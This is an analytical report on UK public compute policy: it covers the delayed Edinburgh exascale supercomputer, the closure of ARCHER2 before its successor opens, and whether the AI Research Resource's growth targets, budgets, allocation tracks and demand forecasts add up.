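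Money looks like a tighter limit than electricity. The Edinburgh machine will have 24 megawatts. Isambard-AI delivers 216.5 petaflops from a 5-megawatt site, so the same technology would deliver slightly more than an exaflop on 24 megawatts. But Isambard-AI's hardware and housing cost over £200 million, and at that rate £330 million would buy about 360 petaflops at most. To reach exascale, UKRI needs nearly three times as much high-precision speed per pound as Bristol got in 2023. Newer chips and a supplier eager for the contract might provide it, particularly as Bristol chose its machine for AI, but it seems fair to call exascale the best case until a supplier has signed.

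### The building, the tender and the missing months

The building is the most advanced part of the project. Contractors started in June 2026, and EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reported in September that the steel frame was complete. They are expanding the capacity of an existing computer room from 6 to 30 megawatts. Cooling and electrical equipment will take up about 70% of the building. The university appears to have built the original room with the £31 million it spent before the cancellation, so that money was probably not wasted. It had also paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection. New connections can take several years, and the National Audit Office says that without this one the machine could not be switched on in 2027.

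In an October 2025 notice, UKRI said it planned to open the tender for the computer on 4 February 2026 and start the contract that September, if DSIT and the Treasury approved the business case in time. The tender opened at the end of July 2026, nearly six months late. According to EPCC (2026), the winner should be known in early 2027 and the service should begin in the first quarter of 2028. The service was originally planned for 2027, the date Chapman still gave MPs in June 2026.

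On 30 July UKRI also announced that the contract was exempt from the Procurement Act on national security grounds and dropped the process it had been preparing under that law. The competition continues outside the Act, so the public will probably learn less about the bids. UKRI cited its requirements and recent government guidance, but did not say whether the change contributed to the delay.

Even the 2028 date leaves little time for delays. A supplier chosen in early 2027 would have less than a year before the planned switch-on in December. Suppliers told the 2023 review to allow about 18 months from contract to working machine, and Isambard-AI took 21. Edinburgh has the advantage that builders are preparing the room before the computer has been chosen. EPCC, which will run the machine, is also taking part in the procurement for the first time. Its director, Mark Parsons, chairs the group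 in charge and hopes EPCC's involvement will shorten the handover.

The 2024 cancellation explains only part of the wait. In a timeline presented to the Foundation for Science and Technology, Parsons dated the first draft of an exascale business case to August 2019, five years before the cancellation. The government of the time did not approve it. UKRI began formal approvals in March 2023, but 16 months later it still had no approved business case and had not opened a tender. Installation in 2025 was already unlikely by then. Even if the old project had been approved and contracted by spring 2025, which would have been quick, suppliers would have needed 18 months to deliver it, so Edinburgh would have had a working machine around the end of 2026.

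That is a little over a year earlier than the current plan. Ten months of the difference match the period without funding, from August 2024 to June 2025, and are the part of the delay most safely attributed to the cancellation. The slip of nearly six months in 2026 had other immediate causes. The two delays can't be separated completely, because the cancellation meant that officials had to prepare a new business case after June 2025, for a machine whose size was undecided. The old project might also have slipped in 2025, as the new one did in 2026. Looking at the whole period, the National Audit Office found that DSIT and UKRI were too slow to replace ARCHER2, and that despite several reviews since 2020 the government did not fund a large step up in capability until 2025.

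Parsons sees one benefit in the delay. Scientists have used the time to adapt many common simulation programs to GPUs, which the new machine will rely on.

### ARCHER2 closes before its successor arrives

ARCHER2 (2026) told users that they would lose access to the supercomputer at 5pm on 20 November 2026, 13 months before its replacement is due to be switched on and even longer before researchers can use it. If the project had kept its funding in 2024 and otherwise moved at the same pace, the gap would have been about three months.

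Parsons wrote that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close the service so early. EPCC runs ARCHER2 and has an obvious interest in keeping it open, but it is reasonable to ask why UKRI made that decision. The National Audit Office gives general reasons for retiring old supercomputers. They often need replacing after about five years, and suppliers become unwilling to support them. ARCHER2 opened in November 2021, so it had reached that age.

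UKRI has mostly argued that the closure will do little harm. Chapman told MPs that researchers would have more computing capacity from November than ARCHER2 provided, and that there should be "no gap for the users". He was counting partly on Mary Coombs, a 24.4-petaflop machine at the Hartree Centre in Cheshire that is slightly faster than ARCHER2. UKRI's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* also describes four smaller national machines costing £76 million. At least two were due to open in summer 2026, and the rest by 2026 to 2027. UKRI has said it will prioritise people who would otherwise have used ARCHER2. These researchers also have access to Jupiter, a much larger machine in Germany, through Britain's membership of the European supercomputing programme.

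Measured in petaflops, the claim is plausible. But ARCHER2 consists almost entirely of ordinary processors, and many of its users' programs are written for them. Those programs can't use the AMD accelerators in Cambridge's Zenith until someone rewrites them. Parsons says that researchers are still adapting many of the more specialised programs, so the users of those programs are among the most likely to lose time. Groups whose simulations need a large part of ARCHER2 at once are too, because several smaller machines can match its total capacity and still be unable to run its biggest jobs.

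The country's loss is harder to estimate, although ARCHER2 has an unusually detailed economic evaluation. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr and colleagues at London Economics, 2025) estimates that the machine will produce £4.3 billion of benefits over its five-year life, or £8.30 for every pound of public money, with a 90% range of £4.60 to £24.10. EPCC quoted the central figure when construction of the new machine began.

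Of the £512 million in costs behind that ratio, £412 million is research grants to the people who used the computer. Spillovers, the gains that the rest of the economy is assumed to make from academic research, make up 87% of the benefits, and Herr acknowledges that they are inherently difficult to value. Excluding the spillovers, the grants and the value of publications, the return is £5.20 per pound on the about £100 million spent on the service itself, which is a better guide to the machine's worth.

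Neither ratio applies directly to the new computer, which the National Audit Office expects to cost around ten times as much as ARCHER2 to build and maintain. The £4.3 billion estimate compares ARCHER2 with having no national supercomputer of its kind. In 2027 many ARCHER2 users will be working on other machines, so a fifth of that figure is not a fair estimate of the loss from a year without it.

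## The 2025 Compute Roadmap and its delivery so far

In July 2025, a month after Reeves revived the Edinburgh project, the UK government published the *UK Compute Roadmap*, which the 2023 review had called for by spring 2024. In it, ministers promised up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030. More than £1 billion would make the AIRR twenty times bigger, and up to £750 million would pay for the Edinburgh machine. That left at most £250 million for software, training and smaller systems.

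The timetable allocates about £250 million of the AIRR money to a phase that began in 2025 and about £750 million to a phase that begins in 2027. Annual spending passes £300 million only in 2029, and any funding after 2030 depends on the next spending review. These promises were firmer than those of 2023 because the Treasury had just completed a spending review, but most of the £1 billion would not be contracted for years.

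### Twenty times 21 AI exaflops

The government wants the AIRR to grow from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 in 2030. This twentyfold target predates the roadmap and comes from the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an independent report that ministers presented to Parliament that January. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) traces both the £1 billion and the expansion to that plan. The starting figure of 21 is the rating of Isambard-AI alone, so it appears to exclude Dawn.

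Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8 times a year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading public machines has grown 1.9 times a year and that of leading company machines 2.7 times. Over five years, those rates multiply performance by about 25 and 143. The comparison is loose because they describe the largest single machines rather than a country's total computing capacity. Still, the target would do little more than keep Britain level with other public systems while companies pulled further ahead. An AIRR of 420 AI exaflops would equal about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind alone had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025.

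Whether £1 billion can buy even this depends partly on how the government counts exaflops. Isambard-AI's hardware and housing cost over £200 million, or about £9.5 million per AI exaflop. At that price the extra 399 exaflops would cost £3.8 billion, so the government needs to get nearly four times as much computing power per pound as it did in Bristol. Some of that improvement could come from counting lower-precision calculations rather than from faster hardware, because the roadmap doesn't specify the precision at which its exaflops must be measured. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Isambard-AI's, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their advertised speed.

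If the government rated the new machines at 4 bits, the hardware itself would need to become only about twice as good per pound, which seems achievable between 2023 and 2029. But researchers who train models with longer numbers would then get roughly ten times today's capacity instead of twenty. The target is harder to reach if the £1 billion also has to cover electricity and staff, which took the cost of Isambard-AI's whole service above £300 million. Each pound would then have to buy nearly six times as much computing.

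### Buying, renting and finding private partners

Dedicated supercomputers are to remain the core of the AIRR because training a large model needs many chips on a fast shared network. Cloud services would cover sudden peaks in demand and much of the inference (running finished models), which is easier to spread across separate computers. The government also hoped private companies would help design, build and perhaps operate new machines, while the state kept control of access. It planned to open competitions for suppliers, including cloud companies, in 2025.

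Cloud capacity can arrive quickly, but access ends with the contract, and the government didn't say whether rented chips would count towards the 420. A private partner could bring construction forward but would expect a return, which the public would pay for over the life of the machine. Ministers insisted that the AIRR should be physically in Britain.

The roadmap also created National Supercomputing Centres to run large machines, look after datasets, write software and train specialists. These specialists would be particularly useful in the AIRR, which has three makes of chip. EPCC became the first centre, and the government promised to name others. UKRI is to assemble a library of real research programs for testing computers, so that future purchases reflect what British researchers do and not "theoretical metrics" (the 420 AI exaflops figure is one such metric).

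Public machines will supply only a small share of the country's compute. The government also planned AI Growth Zones, where private data centres would get better access to electricity and help with planning approval. It forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030, three times its data-centre capacity at the time. Each main site was to reach at least 500 megawatts, a hundred times Isambard-AI's supply. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* had named Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the site of the first zone. A shortage of electricity may delay such projects more than a shortage of money. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported a power shortage at a private site, and Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) identified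 the company behind it as Nscale. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry that covers electricity costs and grid connections, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

### Who gets the time

The government divided AIRR time into three tracks. General use is for short projects by universities, public bodies and companies, with a fairly simple application. Mission-driven science gets longer allocations through themed calls, in fields such as nuclear fusion, materials and medical research. The third track gives AISI and Sovereign AI guaranteed time, and each decides how to use its share. The roadmap gives no percentages for the tracks.

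AISI was to use its time for evaluating AI models, researching the risks of the most advanced systems, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The government justified the guarantee by saying that AISI needed to work independently and at scale in a secure setting. An institute that tests companies' models would be in an awkward position if it had to borrow the companies' computers. It also can't queue for months when a new model comes out. AISI can test many commercial models through their developers' own services, so it probably needs public chips most when it wants to retrain a model or examine its internal workings. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards.

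Sovereign AI passes its AIRR time on to the companies it supports. In June 2026 the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced that those companies would get twice as much AIRR compute as before, but gave no starting figure. Isambard-AI and Dawn are fixed in size, so the extra hours must come from Zenith or from other users. The AIRR evaluation includes 414 university projects, but project counts don't show how much compute time each track uses, because one project that trains a large model can use more than a hundred small ones.

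For the tracks it doesn't reserve, the government adopted the principle "big bets over small wins". The AIRR would be open to everyone, but most of the capacity would go to ambitious projects with credible plans and AI at their core. A good technical argument for this is that equal shares would be too small for some large calculations. If Isambard-AI is busy 85% of the time, it supplies about 40 million GPU-hours a year. Split equally among 414 projects, each would get about 98,000 hours, the same as 11 GPUs running all year. Even allowing for Isambard-AI's faster chips, the 850,000-hour chemistry calculation by Imperial College London and DeepMind would have needed several of those shares.

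The argument for wide access is that nobody knows beforehand which projects will matter. A committee looking for credible plans and clear outcomes will tend to prefer established groups, even though the government also wants the AIRR to encourage experiments. In its study for BIST, Technopolis analysed five years of research publications and found that AI-related work had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. Salmon reports its conclusion that future demand would probably be spread across many fields. But the analysis counted publications, not GPU-hours, and a high growth rate can reflect a small starting base. In *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the trade body techUK warned that a plan devoted to AI could neglect scientists whose work needs other kinds of computer.

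Small projects need so little computing time that supporting them would take little from large ones. A tenth of Isambard-AI's annual hours would support about 800 projects of 5,000 GPU-hours, each enough to run a four-GPU node for about seven weeks. Large projects could use the rest, and the small projects would help show which ideas deserved a large allocation later. The roadmap's weakness is that it guarantees time to two government bodies but no minimum share to newcomers. However, Narayan announced separate funding in June 2026 to give open-source AI developers access to computers, according to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026).

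### What had arrived by December 2026

Zenith in Cambridge is the main addition to the AIRR since the roadmap. DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) gives the AIRR's contribution as £16 million, so UKRI's National Compute Resource presumably paid the other £20 million of the £36 million total. Zenith's two TOP500 entries together have about a third of Isambard-AI's Linpack performance. If its AI performance were in the same proportion, Zenith would add about 7 AI exaflops. The AIRR's gain could be higher, because Zenith's newer chips may do better in low-precision arithmetic, or lower, because part of the machine belongs to the National Compute Resource. Steady growth towards 420 AI exaflops would have taken the AIRR from 21 to 38 by mid-2026, so it was probably behind that pace. This isn't yet a failure, since the government always planned to spend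 most of the money later.

In June 2026 the government announced the largest addition, £750 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) for a new AIRR supercomputer due in 2030. This machine is separate from the £750 million one in Edinburgh. Ministers called the money new, but the roadmap had already set aside about £750 million to expand the AIRR from 2027, and the two sums may well be the same. If so, most of the expansion depends on a single machine due in the target year, and even a short delay could mean missing the target. The Next Web's *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (2026) pointed out that commercial systems might overtake the new machine before it opens.

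The new supercomputer will combine several types of chip, and £400 million of its budget is for specialised ones. The government planned to award £150 million of this in summer 2026 through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product not yet on the market if it meets an agreed specification. It hopes British chip designers such as Fractile and Olix will win some of the orders.

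That could give young companies the first large customer they need. It is riskier for researchers because the £150 million is for inference chips, which may add many AI exaflops without helping anybody train a model. New chips also start with little software, so adding a fourth or fifth set of programming tools could leave expensive hardware idle until somebody adapts users' programs to it.

AIRRPORT, the planned access portal, is meant to let people submit jobs, move work and manage data across the whole AIRR from one place, which matters more as the machines become more varied. In August 2026 even the two Cambridge machines did not yet work that way, because Zenith had a separate login. In its June description of the AIRR, the government named Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith but no cloud service, though a list of supercomputers might leave out a small cloud contract.

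The roadmap also promised to prevent "cliff-edges" in the supply of compute, but ARCHER2's closure before the new Edinburgh machine opens has created one.

The change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham in 2026 seems to have disrupted the programme much less than the 2024 election did. Both men are Labour, and Narayan was AI minister under each. BIST took over the AIRR from DSIT. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion plan under Burnham, including £750 million for a supercomputer and British chips. These sums match the June plan, so the new government appears to have kept it. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, added £60 million to the Sovereign AI fund. Ministers had begun to present the programme more as a matter of national independence. According to SC Media UK, MPs had warned that Britain might not be able to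 rely on its allies for critical technology.

### What the machines might return, and how much Britain needs

BIST's benefits report estimates a return of £6 per pound of public spending, so the spending would still break even if the true benefits were only a sixth as large. But in the ARCHER2 study by Herr and colleagues, spillovers to the wider economy made up 87% of the benefits. If the same share applied to BIST's estimate, excluding spillovers would reduce the return to about 80p per pound, below break-even.

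Multiplying the whole £2 billion by six would also be a mistake, because each later machine would probably return less per pound unless new uses for AI appeared faster than the capacity to run them. The first AIRR machines relieved a severe shortage and presumably served some of the most valuable projects first.

Technopolis's demand forecast should be treated with even more caution. According to Salmon, it put demand for AI compute at 33 billion to 40 billion H100 GPU-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Converting those hours into chips, and then into electricity at Isambard-AI's power use per GPU, gives a sense of the scale.

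| | GPU-hours a year | Chips running nonstop | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 48 million | 5,448 | 5 megawatts |
| Technopolis, current demand | 33–40 billion | 3.8–4.6 million | 3.5–4.2 gigawatts |
| Technopolis, 2031 | 1.1 trillion | about 126 million | about 115 gigawatts |

Computers in Britain can't be supplying these hours. Current demand alone would take about twice as much power as all the data-centre capacity the country had in 2025. It would also take about a quarter of the world total of 15 million H100-equivalents given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The hours also conflict with Technopolis's own estimate that national facilities meet around 15% of British demand, because 15% of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, the output of roughly a hundred Isambard-AIs.

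More likely, the hours refer to the whole world, where it is believable that a quarter of installed chips are running at any moment. The 15% came from a survey and may be a percentage of a different total. Either way, the figure of 33 billion to 40 billion hours is not a sound basis for deciding how many chips Britain needs.

The growth rate may be more useful than the totals. The forecast implies that demand will grow about thirtyfold in roughly five years, nearly doubling each year. If British demand grew that fast and all the national facilities grew twentyfold, as the AIRR is supposed to, their share of demand would fall from 15% to about 10%.
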